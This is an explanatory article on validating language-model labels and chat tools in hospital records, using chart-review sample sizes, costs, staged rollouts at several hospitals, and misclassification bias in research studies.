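Two real projects had the same difficulty. At Duke, reviewers had read the charts of all 3,336 patients, so Tang and colleagues could draw repeated samples and compare the resulting estimates with the true values. For recurrence within three years, each sample included all the flagged charts and 125 unflagged ones. The true sensitivity was 63%, but 95% of the estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

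Wang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *A chart review process aided by natural language processing*, tested a set of billing codes for self-harm among 62,129 patients with obesity at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. After reviewing 530 charts, they estimated the codes' sensitivity at 82%, with a range of 49% to 92%. They found only one missed case among 265 unflagged charts, but that chart represented about 54 patients.

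### Looking where missed cases are likely

Reviewers can narrow the range by focusing on unflagged patients who are more likely to have infections. *Epidemiologic and economic evaluation of automated surgical site infection indicators* (Burke, Mullins and Fraser, 2025) examined six warning signs used by surveillance software in the 21-hospital Cleveland Clinic system. The most sensitive was an antibiotic given after the routine preventive doses. Of the infected patients, 97% received one, while 65% of uninfected patients did not.

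If those rates applied to the patients the infection label doesn't flag, about 3,350 of them would have had such an antibiotic, including 19 of the 20 with missed infections. A random sample of 1,000 of those 3,350 charts would contain about six missed infections instead of two, and the range for sensitivity would narrow to roughly 80% to 96%.

That calculation assumes that the other 6,200 unflagged charts contain almost no infections. A language model may be most likely to miss infections that another clinic treated, and those patients may have no antibiotic order in the hospital's record, so reviewers should read some of the other charts too. Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption when they found no relevant term in the billing codes or notes of 47,308 patients and counted them as free of self-harm without reading their charts.

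The benefit also depends on how well the warning sign separates the groups. Tang and colleagues sampled more heavily from patients with higher RECUR scores. Even dividing the reviewers' effort perfectly would have reduced the variance of the estimate by only 7% to 19%, and in practice the method was not consistently better than random sampling.

### Measured time and money

The assumption of 15 minutes per chart matches the low end of an estimate from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026) estimate that manual review for a disease of the esophagus takes 15 to 20 minutes per record. Reviewers timed by Wang and colleagues were faster, with a median of 11.4 minutes per chart, or 6.0 minutes when software highlighted relevant terms. Infection prevention staff at Cleveland Clinic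 needed an average of two minutes to rule out an infection.

| Pace of review | Minutes per chart | Hours for 1,474 charts | Hours for 6,950 charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues, infection staff | 2 | 49 | 232 |
| Wang and colleagues, with highlighting | 6 | 147 | 695 |
| Wang and colleagues, without highlighting | 11.4 | 280 | 1,320 |
| Ketchem and colleagues, trained clinician | 15 to 20 | 370 to 490 | 1,740 to 2,320 |

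The totals based on Wang and colleagues' times are probably too low, because they are multiples of the median time and a few charts take much longer, up to 93 minutes. Highlighting may also draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the text.

The Cleveland pace is plausible for routine surveillance. *Business intelligence for detecting possible surgical site infections from post-cesarean section operation* reports similar times from a Thai hospital, about two minutes for a patient without an infection and five for a patient with one. But building a reference standard requires more care than a routine check, and having two people review each chart independently doubles the hours.

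Cleveland Clinic's staff spent 401 hours in 2023 on 12,027 charts that turned out to show no infection, at an estimated cost of $18,602, or about $46 an hour. At that rate and 15 minutes per chart, the stratified design would cost about $17,000 and the 6,950-chart design about $81,000. Physicians would cost more. In the breast cancer project described in *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five surgeons spent about 1,025 hours on 1,336 cases, or 46 minutes per case, though they were building a research dataset rather than checking a single label.

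The model's fees are usually smaller. Ketchem and colleagues paid roughly $0.50 to $0.80 per patient to use an older GPT-4 model, and *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a cost of $0.021 per note for a system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment. The Pennsylvania team also spent about 40 hours extracting records and 60 to 80 hours building and refining the pipeline.

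### Spending fewer hours

A hospital may already have part of its reference standard. Infection prevention staff routinely confirm surgical infections, so the hospital can run the label on those patients without a new review, as Stanford did. But infections that surveillance missed are also missing from the test, which can make the label look more sensitive than it is.

Reviewers can also work in batches and stop once the result is clear. Wang and colleagues read ten charts at a time and planned to stop when the plausible range for PPV lay entirely above or entirely below 75%. That happened after 120 charts, when the PPV was 60% with a range of 47% to 72%. They read the other 410 anyway to test the method, and the final PPV was 63%. Stopping early would have avoided 77% of the chart reviews.

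A hospital that requires a PPV of at least 25% for the infection label could probably decide whether the label meets that requirement after checking 100 flagged charts. If 38 of them showed infections, the range for the PPV would be about 28% to 48%, which is above the requirement. Checking a similar number of charts works much less well for estimating sensitivity. After 120 charts, Wang and colleagues' estimate had a range of 21% to 94%.

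### The cost of testing subgroups

A model can have a sensitivity of 90% overall but a much lower sensitivity for one group of patients. To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for each group, reviewers need about 139 infections in every group. In the example, a group that makes up 10% of the patients would have only 20 infections a year, as many as the small hospital.

Comparing groups takes even more charts. Suppose the label catches 90% of infections in one group and 80% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, reviewers need about 200 infections in each group. At a 2% infection rate, they would have to review 20,000 charts in total, which would take 5,000 hours. The stratified sample would not help because it contains only about two missed infections across both groups.

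Checking PPV takes less chart review. A group with 10% of the flagged charts would have about 47, and if 18 of them showed infections, the range for that group's PPV would be roughly 26% to 53%. That is precise enough to find a serious problem with false alarms. Hospitals should also compare types of operation. At Cleveland Clinic, the surveillance software flagged 25% of cesarean sections and 78% of hysterectomies for review, so a hospital that performs many hysterectomies would have far more charts to read.

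Wong and colleagues could compare the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity because software, not people, identified the 7,401 sepsis cases from cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. They acknowledge that this method doesn't fully agree with physician review. Surgical infections would be harder to identify this way because structured data can miss them.

### One external validation or repeated local ones

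Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. They propose recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before use and repeats the test at intervals.

They argue this partly because researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, not for their resemblance to the patients the tool will be used on. They also point out that many models use data about how a hospital operates. If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they say, we would have to ask how that was possible. A model's usefulness also depends on what staff do with its output, which an outside dataset can't show. The hospital would first test the model on past records, then run it silently,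 and then adjust it using the results.

The sepsis results support the argument for local testing, but outside evidence is still useful because it can spare a hospital hundreds of hours of work on a tool that has already failed elsewhere. Small hospitals need this evidence most, because their own results are so imprecise.

A small hospital can test whether its own results clearly contradict the outside result. Suppose a supplier reports a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital runs the label on 30 known infections from the past year and a half. It should expect about three misses. If the label were as good as reported, seven or more misses would occur only about 3% of the time, so that many should stop the project. Three misses would make a very low sensitivity unlikely, though they wouldn't prove that it is 90%.

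If the hospital in the main example reviewed 1,474 charts every year, it would spend 370 hours each time, plus time on extra tests after major updates. Having experts check every output would be too expensive at scale. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes a project that paid experts $9.17 to assess each answer. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer every working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

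### Sharing the work

The main objection to local validation is that small hospitals can't afford it. Christopher Longhurst, a senior executive at UC San Diego Health, answered a similar objection about the cost of governance committees by saying, "Well, then you shouldn't be doing AI alerts" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*, published during the Biden administration). His position is reasonable for a tool that could harm patients if nobody checks it, but it would limit the benefits of safer tools to large hospitals. More money also wouldn't give a hospital with only 20 infections a year more cases to check.

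Shared test centers would spread the cost among hospitals. When the article appeared, the Coalition for Health AI and senior federal officials supported a national network of laboratories to test health algorithms. Longhurst called such laboratories "necessary but not sufficient". A laboratory could test the infection label on thousands of charts from many hospitals and measure its performance in subgroups that no single hospital could study, but it could not reproduce every hospital's templates or show whether local staff have time to read the flagged charts.

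Vendor software could reduce the technical work. Epic announced a suite that would collect data automatically and show a model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The company said it would publish the monitoring template so that hospitals could also use the software with other suppliers' tools. Seth Hain, an Epic executive, described mapping the data as the most time-consuming part of validation. That may be true when the outcome is already in a structured field, as with readmission, but somebody still has to read the charts for the infection label. Hospitals that use a vendor's software to test the same vendor's model should check for themselves how the software defines a correct answer.

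**Pooled reference sets** deal with the shortage of cases. Seven hospitals that each perform 1,000 operations a year would together have about 140 infections, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within about 5 points. They would need the same written definition and the same version of the label, but they wouldn't have to exchange patient records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system ran the same analysis on its own data and shared only the results. The seven hospitals could likewise share only their counts of caught and missed infections. The pooled figure would be an average, so each hospital should still compare its own count with it. If the label caught 126 of the 140 infections overall but only 12 of 20 at one hospital, that hospital should look for the cause in its notes or its record pipeline before using the label.

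## Testing the tool inside the live record system

Chart review tests a tool on finished records. In daily use, a note may still be unsigned when the model runs, a laboratory feed may be down, and the recipient may have no time to read the output. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites several studies that found a large gap between models' performance in tests and in use. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions in the tests, which rarely include the messy questions and back-and-forth of real use. Few projects get far enough to measure that gap. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counts only six pilot deployments, compared with 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks.

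A hospital can limit the risk by going live in steps. It starts with a silent run, then shows the output to a few staff in a pilot, and then releases the tool to one group after another.

### The silent run

A silent run hides the tool's output from the staff who treat patients, so its errors can't affect care. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests silent runs for high-risk uses of language models, partly because a full randomized trial isn't always feasible.

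The run tests the record pipeline as much as the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart-rhythm treatment, recommends checking for missing data, delays and patients the model was not built for. For the infection label, the chart reviewers read notes that surgeons had already signed and filed. A live pipeline might run at midnight, before the surgeons sign that day's notes, or skip a clinic that uses a different type of note. The model could then answer "no" for a patient whose notes it never received, and this answer would look the same as a "no" based on the patient's notes. The hospital therefore needs to log how many notes the model received for each patient.

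The number of flags is another check, and *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists it among the things to measure at this stage. In the example of 10,000 operations a year, the label should produce about 73 flags in eight weeks, and random variation would usually leave the count between 56 and 90. A hospital that got 30 or 120 flags should find out why before showing them to anyone.

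A silent run also shows whether the output arrives in time to be useful. In the invented surgeon's note, the surgeon had opened the wound and started an antibiotic before there was any text for the model to process. A flag that evening could help infection specialists count the case, but the surgeon would already know about the infection. The hospital can compare when each flag appeared with when treatment began. If nearly all the flags come later, alerting surgeons serves no purpose, even if the flags are accurate.

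Eight weeks would include only about 31 infections, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes differences in how researchers define and report silent trials, and a lack of formal guidance. Two hospitals that report a successful silent run may therefore have done quite different tests.

Chat tools are harder to run silently because they do nothing until a user asks a question. The hospital can still test them with typical questions and measure their speed under load. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a test at a Japanese university hospital. When simultaneous requests increased from four to 16, the server's total output rose from 544 to 908 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each request therefore ran at less than half the earlier speed.

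### The pilot and the staged release

A pilot shows how staff use a tool's output. At Stanford, 162 clinicians tried GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages for five weeks, and their average rate of use was 20%, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals*. The clinicians still reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, so low use doesn't always mean a tool has failed.

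For the infection label, unread flags would matter more, because specialists can't confirm an infection in a chart they never open. A pilot on two surgical services would show how many flags the specialists open, how long each one takes to review and how often they disagree with the label.

A wider release tests capacity, cost and security. Duke's security staff reviewed Scout from January to April 2026, while a limited group was already using it. Yeh and colleagues report that testers tried and failed to extract one patient's data while working in another's record. But they found that the standalone version relied on the record system to control which patients a user could see, and that nobody could independently verify the audit logs. Duke resolved these issues before the wider release.

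Costs also changed with use. In one week in June, tasks rose by 55% while active users rose by 9%, so a budget based on the number of users would have been too low. After the July release, weekly model fees peaked at an estimated $11,926. A request that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for one limited to the past 30 days. Duke replaced the unlimited option with a two-year window. That presumably saved money, but summaries may now omit an operation from three years ago.

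*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop, using criteria that the hospital has set in advance. For the infection label, the criteria might look like this:

| Stage | What it can reveal | Result that should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Missing notes, delays, an unexpected number of flags | The model receives no notes for more than 2% of patients |
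| Small pilot | Whether staff read the flags, and how long each check takes | Specialists leave a third of flags unread, or fewer than a quarter of flagged patients have infections |
| Staged release | Heavy load, rising costs, differences between services, unplanned uses | One service has far more missed infections than the others, or surgeons begin using the specialists' list to decide treatment |

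### How Stanford built ChatEHR

SecureGPT, the copy-and-paste tool that Stanford opened in January 2024, worked poorly for long charts, so the team began connecting language models directly to the record. The resulting platform, ChatEHR, lets users choose data types and a time range, then assembles that part of the chart and sends it to a model. Shah and colleagues say it can handle a patient history of 20 million tokens by processing the text in pieces.

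The platform supports a chat window inside the record and "automations", which apply a fixed prompt to a fixed set of data. Stanford tried two automations between February and October 2024 and got opposite results.

The first prepared summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic. It used a year of notes to describe each new patient's symptoms, medications, imaging results and reason for referral. Three physicians tried it over six weeks with 29 patients, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. The second drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses caring for patients with acute chest pain. It drew on medications, test results and the measurements that nurses chart during a shift. Six nurses evaluated the drafts, and only one-eighth were usable.

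Shah and colleagues concluded that the nursing tool needed substantial changes to its prompt and data, and that both tools needed custom data retrieval. The clinic's task was probably easier because physicians had already described most of the relevant facts in prose, while writing a shift summary requires picking out what matters from many separate measurements. Both pilots were small. If each clinic patient had one summary, the true usable share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 82%. But the difference between the two tasks is large enough to show that success with one kind of summary is weak evidence of success with another, even at the same hospital.

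After the pilots, Stanford put seven automations into routine use. One is the infection screening tool described earlier. Stanford's target is for reviewers to confirm 10% of the patients it flags, a slightly higher share than in the test by Miranti and colleagues. Other automations screen for patients who might qualify for hospice care, for joint care by surgeons and other physicians, or for transfer to a unit for less severely ill patients.

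Stanford tracks whether anyone acts on these suggestions, which a test of accuracy alone would not show. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to inpatient hospice. At those rates, 100 rated suggestions lead to about 16 referrals. For joint surgical care, clinicians agreed with 78% and the service saw half of the confirmed patients, or about 39 for every 100 rated suggestions. Some of the drop is reasonable, because a clinician's agreement could mean only that a patient might become suitable later.

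Leaders reviewed the chat window's own pilot in August 2025 and approved the general release that began on September 9. In about three months, 1,075 of the roughly 7,000 eligible people completed the training video and became users. About 100 used the tool on a typical day. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but some took up to 50 when the record was large. For the most complex patients, assembling the record took more than 95% of the waiting time, so a faster model would have saved little time.

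### Counting the errors in ChatEHR's summaries

Stanford checked the summaries for two types of unsupported claims. A hallucination is a claim that has no basis in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy is a claim that contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 when the chart has 3.5.

The team took a 10% sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025, which contained 719 summaries. Software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each passage of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 passages from the record that were closest in meaning. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether those passages supported each clinically relevant fact in the summary. Another prompt sorted the unsupported facts into the two types and graded the worst harm they could cause.

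On average, each summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, or 2.33 unsupported claims in total. Half of the summaries had one or none, so the other half averaged about four. A sample of 447 summaries from July, before the general release, had a similar average of 2.49. Most of the errors that people reviewed from that earlier sample involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or mistaken inferences about the care plan.

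If the sample was representative, ChatEHR produced about 85 summaries a day, containing roughly 200 unsupported claims in total. These were not necessarily all dangerous, since a wrong author's name counts the same as a wrong dose. Shah and colleagues report how many unsupported claims the judge found, but not its harm grades.

The count could also be too high or too low. If the software failed to retrieve the passage that supported a true statement, the judge would probably label the statement a hallucination. But a summary that repeated a mistake from the chart would pass, and the method doesn't count omissions. Shah and colleagues give no figure for how often clinicians agreed with the judge on these summaries. The averages are therefore more useful for comparing versions of ChatEHR than as exact error rates.

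User feedback was more favorable. Only about 5% of users rated any answers, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive. For the most common task, summarizing a patient's history, 73% were positive. These figures are compatible with the judge's results if many of the errors were trivial or users didn't notice them.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (*Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, 2026) studied a chat tool at an unnamed academic medical center, though most of them work at Stanford and the tool closely resembles ChatEHR. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker. Residents used the tool often but seldom rated it. If more nurse practitioners and fewer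 physicians had given ratings, the tool would have looked better even with the same answers.

### The $2.2 million estimate

Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves time worth about $2.2 million a year. They assume that 100 people a day each make three queries, that each query saves ten minutes, and that an hour of a physician's time costs $120:

100 × 3 × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day

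50 hours × $120 × 365 days = $2.19 million a year

The number of queries is realistic, since ChatEHR's logs show an average of about 281 answers a day over the first 12 weeks. But nobody measured the ten minutes that each query is assumed to save, and the estimated savings are proportional to that figure. If each query saved two minutes, the savings would be about $440,000. The estimate also values everyone's time at a physician's wage, although the users include residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

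Duke's randomized trial offers a partial check, though the comparison is rough because it tested a different tool, Scout. Clinicians in seven specialties completed tasks with and without Scout and were 37.6% faster with it. At that rate, a tool saves ten minutes only if the task would otherwise take about 27. Preparing for a complicated new patient could easily take that long, but finding a single test result probably wouldn't.

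ChatEHR's model fees average $0.16 per query, the cost of about five seconds of a physician's time at $120 an hour, so even a small time saving would cover them. The salaries of the staff who built and run ChatEHR are a larger expense, and saving time doesn't automatically offset them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the saved time often comes in fragments too short for other work.

ChatEHR saved an estimated $6 million in its first year, but some of the reported financial benefit is new revenue. The automation that finds patients for the less intensive unit saves about $100,000 in labor a year. Its larger benefit is an estimated $2.4 million to $3.3 million in revenue, because each transfer frees a bed for a sicker patient, though a hospital with empty beds would not gain that revenue.

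### A locally run model in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built a similar chat tool but runs the model on its own computers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which uses the openly available model Qwen3-235B and opens inside the hospital's Epic record system. The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for research and automated coding. The hospital notified the Belgian regulator of the assistant as an in-house medical device with a risk profile corresponding to class IIa.

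For each question, the software gives the model basic patient data and up to 20 documents from the hospital's record, with a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also add recent documents from other hospitals through a regional network. The answer comes with a list of sources.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it. The pilot exposed faults that a test on stored charts could easily have missed. In the first week, the icon that opens the assistant was missing for some patients, and the software sometimes failed to retrieve documents. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology results. The team traced an omission in a summary to pathology results that the hospital's system had indexed incorrectly.

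Physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Omissions were the most common complaint. The only reported hallucination was a statement that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. The physician pointed out that this was true but nobody had written it down, so the assistant's claim was still unsupported.

Saint-Luc then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students across the hospital. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and 55% of them used it at least once a week. Users rated less than 1% of the answers, down from 5.8% in the pilot. Griot and colleagues suspect that the volunteers in the pilot were unusually engaged, and suggest that hospitals check random samples of conversations instead of relying on ratings. Their study did not measure time savings or clinical outcomes, because that would have required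 a controlled design.

### Automatic drafts in Seoul

In the Y-KNOT project at Severance Hospital in Seoul, software drafts discharge notes for emergency patients and assessments before anesthesia, and a physician edits them. Users don't chat with the model. Emergency physicians request a draft the same way they order a drug, while the anesthesia drafts run on a schedule before planned surgery. In *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the hospital adapted a small model with 8 billion parameters to handle notes that mix Korean and English. Korean rules require hospitals to keep medical records on servers in the country, and the whole system runs inside the hospital.

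Before release, two physicians rated 100 drafts of each type. As at Stanford, the tool did much better on one task than the other, averaging 4.73 out of 5 for safety on the emergency drafts and 3.88 on the anesthesia drafts. In 33 of the 200 ratings of anesthesia drafts (16.5%), the physician thought the draft would have a negative effect on medical decisions. The hospital released both types anyway, after sharing the results with everyone involved and showing physicians examples of errors. Piloting the anesthesia drafts further would have been more cautious.

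The share of emergency discharge notes that physicians completed rose from 92.7% in April and May 2024 to 98.0% in the same months of 2025. The drafts may have helped, but the comparison has no control group, and the hospital had also faced a severe staff shortage after a mass resignation of residents.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) timed the emergency drafts in a simulated record system. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited the model's drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Practice could explain some of that improvement, since the physicians had already worked through every case once. Independent reviewers who didn't know how each note was written rated the edited notes slightly higher than the handwritten ones.

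An audit of the 50 drafts found six with omissions and one that described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

The tool typically saved about 35 seconds per note. The department's emergency physicians discharge roughly 42,000 patients a year, so it could save about 400 hours annually. If each of ChatEHR's 300 daily queries also saved 35 seconds, the time saved would be worth about $128,000 a year. Using a model to search a long chart probably saves more time than using one to draft a short note, but the Seoul result shows how much the $2.2 million figure depends on the time saved per query, which has not been measured.

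### What the projects measured

| | ChatEHR (Stanford) | Scout (Duke) | Saint-Luc | Y-KNOT (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Chat and seven automations | Single requests, answers with citations | Chat with a list of sources | Automatic drafts of two documents |
| Reported users | 1,075 | 2,635 | 1,028 | Not reported |
| Check for errors | Model judge, 719 summaries | Manual review of 187 claims | User reports | Ratings of 200 drafts, audit of 50 |
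| Time saved | Assumed: 10 minutes per query | Randomized trial: 37.6% | Not measured | Simulation: about 35 seconds per note |
| Effect on patients' health | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The error results from Duke and Stanford are not directly comparable. Stanford found 0.73 hallucinations per summary, while Duke's reviewers found no invented content in 187 claims. Finding none in 187 claims is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, or one invented claim in a summary of 50 statements.

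The projects' findings on how clinicians use these tools are more consistent. Clinicians at Stanford, Duke and Saint-Luc mainly asked for summaries and facts from the chart. In routine use at Saint-Luc, clinicians sought help with clinical decisions in only 11% of conversations. Stanford and Saint-Luc both found that voluntary ratings were too sparse to serve as the main safety check. Both also had trouble getting the right data to the model, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

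None of the projects measured whether patients recovered faster, had fewer complications or suffered harm from an error. Such effects are hard to detect. Suppose a hospital hopes that alerts to surgeons will reduce the readmission rate among patients with wound infections from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 290 infected patients with the alerts and 290 without. At 200 infections a year, reaching those numbers would take nearly three years.

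A hospital can get an earlier indication of the tool's effect from a measure closer to the tool's purpose, such as the number of days between the first symptom and treatment. *AI as an intervention* recommends a similar approach for silent trials, using an early outcome that correlates with the one the hospital wants to improve. If the hospital releases the alerts to its surgical services in random order, it can compare services that have them with those still waiting. Randomizing the order takes little work, but the hospital has to plan it before the release, because no comparison group remains once every surgeon has the alerts.

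## Using automated labels in research

Unless researchers check the charts, the infection label's errors go straight into their dataset and can change the published result.

Suppose researchers use the label to compare two antibiotics, drug A and drug B, that surgeons give before an operation to prevent infection. In truth, 4% of patients on drug A develop an infection and 2% of those on drug B do. The relative risk, which is one group's risk divided by the other's, is therefore 2.0. With the label's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97%, the researchers would see something else:

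flagged share = sensitivity × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

drug A: 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.03 × 0.96 = 6.5%

drug B: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 4.7%

The relative risk in the data is 1.37, so a doubling of risk looks like an increase of about a third, an error epidemiologists call misclassification bias. False alarms add about 2.9 percentage points to the measured risk in each group, which makes the groups look more alike. The risk difference is less distorted than the ratio, at 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.0, so papers should report both.

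### False alarms do more damage than missed cases

Missed infections alone do not change the relative risk if the label misses the same share in both groups. A label that produced no false alarms but missed 10% of infections would show risks of 3.6% and 1.8%, and the relative risk would still be 2.0. *Real-World Data* (2024), the FDA's guidance on using health records and insurance claims in drug studies, advises that high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity when a study estimates a risk ratio, provided the errors are equally common in both groups.

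| Version of the label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drug A | Drug B | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 97% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 1.37 |
| Catches every infection | 100% | 97% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 1.39 |
| Misses more, few false alarms | 70% | 99.5% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.74 |
| No false alarms | 90% | 100% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 2.00 |

A tool that works well for screening can therefore be unsuitable for research. The Stanford infection tool detected every known infection but had a specificity of 69.4%. With those error rates, the two drugs would appear to have infection risks of 33% and 32%, a relative risk of 1.04. A research group that reuses a hospital's screening label may need to rewrite the prompt to require stronger evidence of infection, then measure the error rates again.

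The label can also distort a study if researchers use it to choose patients. Suppose a new treatment cuts readmissions among patients with wound infections from 30% to 20%, and a trial enrolls everyone the label flags. Only 38% of them have an infection. If the other 62% have a readmission rate of 10% with or without the treatment, the overall rate falls from 17.6% to 13.8%, so the treatment's 10-point benefit would look like 3.8 points.

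### When the errors differ between groups

So far, the label's error rate has been the same for both drugs. Differential misclassification, in which the error rate differs between the groups being compared, is more dangerous because it can make an effect appear where none exists.

An automated label's specificity could differ between two drugs because patients on one drug have more notes. Suppose each note about an uninfected patient has a 0.5% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. A patient with six notes then has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, and a patient with ten notes has about a 5% chance. If drug A requires extra follow-up visits and so produces more notes, the label's specificity could be 95% for drug A and 97% for drug B, even though the model treats every note the same way.

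If both drugs had a true infection risk of 2%, the label would flag 6.7% of patients on drug A and 4.7% of those on drug B. The relative risk would appear to be 1.41, although the true value is 1.0.

The FDA warns that differential errors can bias a result in either direction. Clinicians can also introduce these errors. A surgeon who chose drug A for a patient may watch the wound more closely or describe it differently. The agency suggests hiding the treatment from the people who review charts, for example by redacting it. Researchers can hide it from a language model by removing the drug names from the notes, but this won't correct for differences in the number of notes.

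Using one model to extract both the drug and the outcome can also cause problems, because a single misreading can corrupt both. For example, a study might have 5,000 patients on each of two drugs, with 100 infections in each group. In the notes of 50 uninfected patients on drug B, the model misreads a copied passage about an earlier operation and records "drug A" and "infection: yes". Drug A then appears to have 150 infections among 5,050 patients, and drug B 100 among 4,950. The relative risk is 1.47, although the model was wrong about only 0.5% of the patients. Taking the drug from the hospital's medication records instead of the notes would remove this link between the errors.

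### Why a larger dataset does not help

Including more patients reduces random error but does not change the kinds of mistakes in the labels. The table shows the 95% range researchers would typically calculate in the example where the drugs are equally safe but the label's specificity differs.

| Patients per group | Apparent relative risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.41 | 0.85 to 2.36 |
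| 5,000 | 1.41 | 1.20 to 1.66 |
| 500,000 | 1.41 | 1.39 to 1.44 |

The true value is 1.0. The smallest study's range includes it, so its researchers would probably report no clear difference. The largest study's range excludes it at a high level of confidence. This matters particularly for language models because they make it easy to label hundreds of thousands of charts, and the usual ranges don't account for errors in the labels.

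Flatiron's VALID framework repeats analyses with known answers, which may reveal a problem. To correct the result, researchers need information about the errors, which they can use in three ways.

### Correcting the rates directly

The Rogan–Gladen correction rearranges the formula for the flagged share to recover the true risk:

true risk = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

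drug A: (0.0648 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87 = 4%

drug B: (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87 = 2%

This restores the relative risk of 2.0. It needs only three numbers per group, and researchers can apply it to published results if the paper gives the label's error rates.

Its weakness is that it depends heavily on specificity when the outcome is rare. If the researchers assumed a specificity of 96% instead of 97%, they would calculate a relative risk of 3.35, and at 98% they would get 1.64. At 95%, the corrected risk for drug B would be below zero, which suggests that the error rates don't fit the data.

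Researchers need about 1,120 uninfected charts to measure specificity to within one percentage point, by the same formula used for sensitivity. That precision is still too low to choose between 1.64 and 3.35. Measuring specificity to within half a point takes about 4,470 uninfected charts.

Applying one correction to both groups can also increase the bias from differential error. In the example with equal true risks, a validation sample that mixed the two groups evenly would give a specificity of about 96%. If the researchers used that figure for both drugs, they would calculate risks of 3.1% and 0.9%, and the false relative risk would grow from 1.41 to 3.65. Using the correct specificity for each drug gives a risk of 2% for both. Researchers therefore need to measure the errors separately in each group before using this method to compare the groups.

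### Quantitative bias analysis

Researchers rarely know the error rates exactly. In a quantitative bias analysis, they repeat the correction with a range of plausible error rates and see how much the answer changes. For a relative risk, the calculation is:

corrected relative risk = corrected risk for drug A ÷ corrected risk for drug B

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives each group's corrected risk, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity. The table starts from the original comparison, in which the label flagged 6.5% and 4.7% of patients, and keeps sensitivity at 90%.

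| Specificity, drug A | Specificity, drug B | Corrected risk, A | Corrected risk, B | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 97% | 97% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.00 |
| 96% | 96% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 3.35 |
| 96% | 97% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.44 |
| 95% | 97% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.87 |

If specificity is the same for both drugs, drug A looks worse in every row, and only the size of the effect is in doubt. A two-point difference in specificity is enough to reverse the conclusion. Sensitivity matters less here, as long as it is the same in both groups. It cancels out of the ratio if specificity is also the same, and has very little effect in the last two rows, where specificity differs.

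In a fuller version, researchers draw thousands of random values for the error rates from ranges based on the validation sample, calculate the relative risk for each draw, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They also have to add the random error that comes from studying a limited number of patients.

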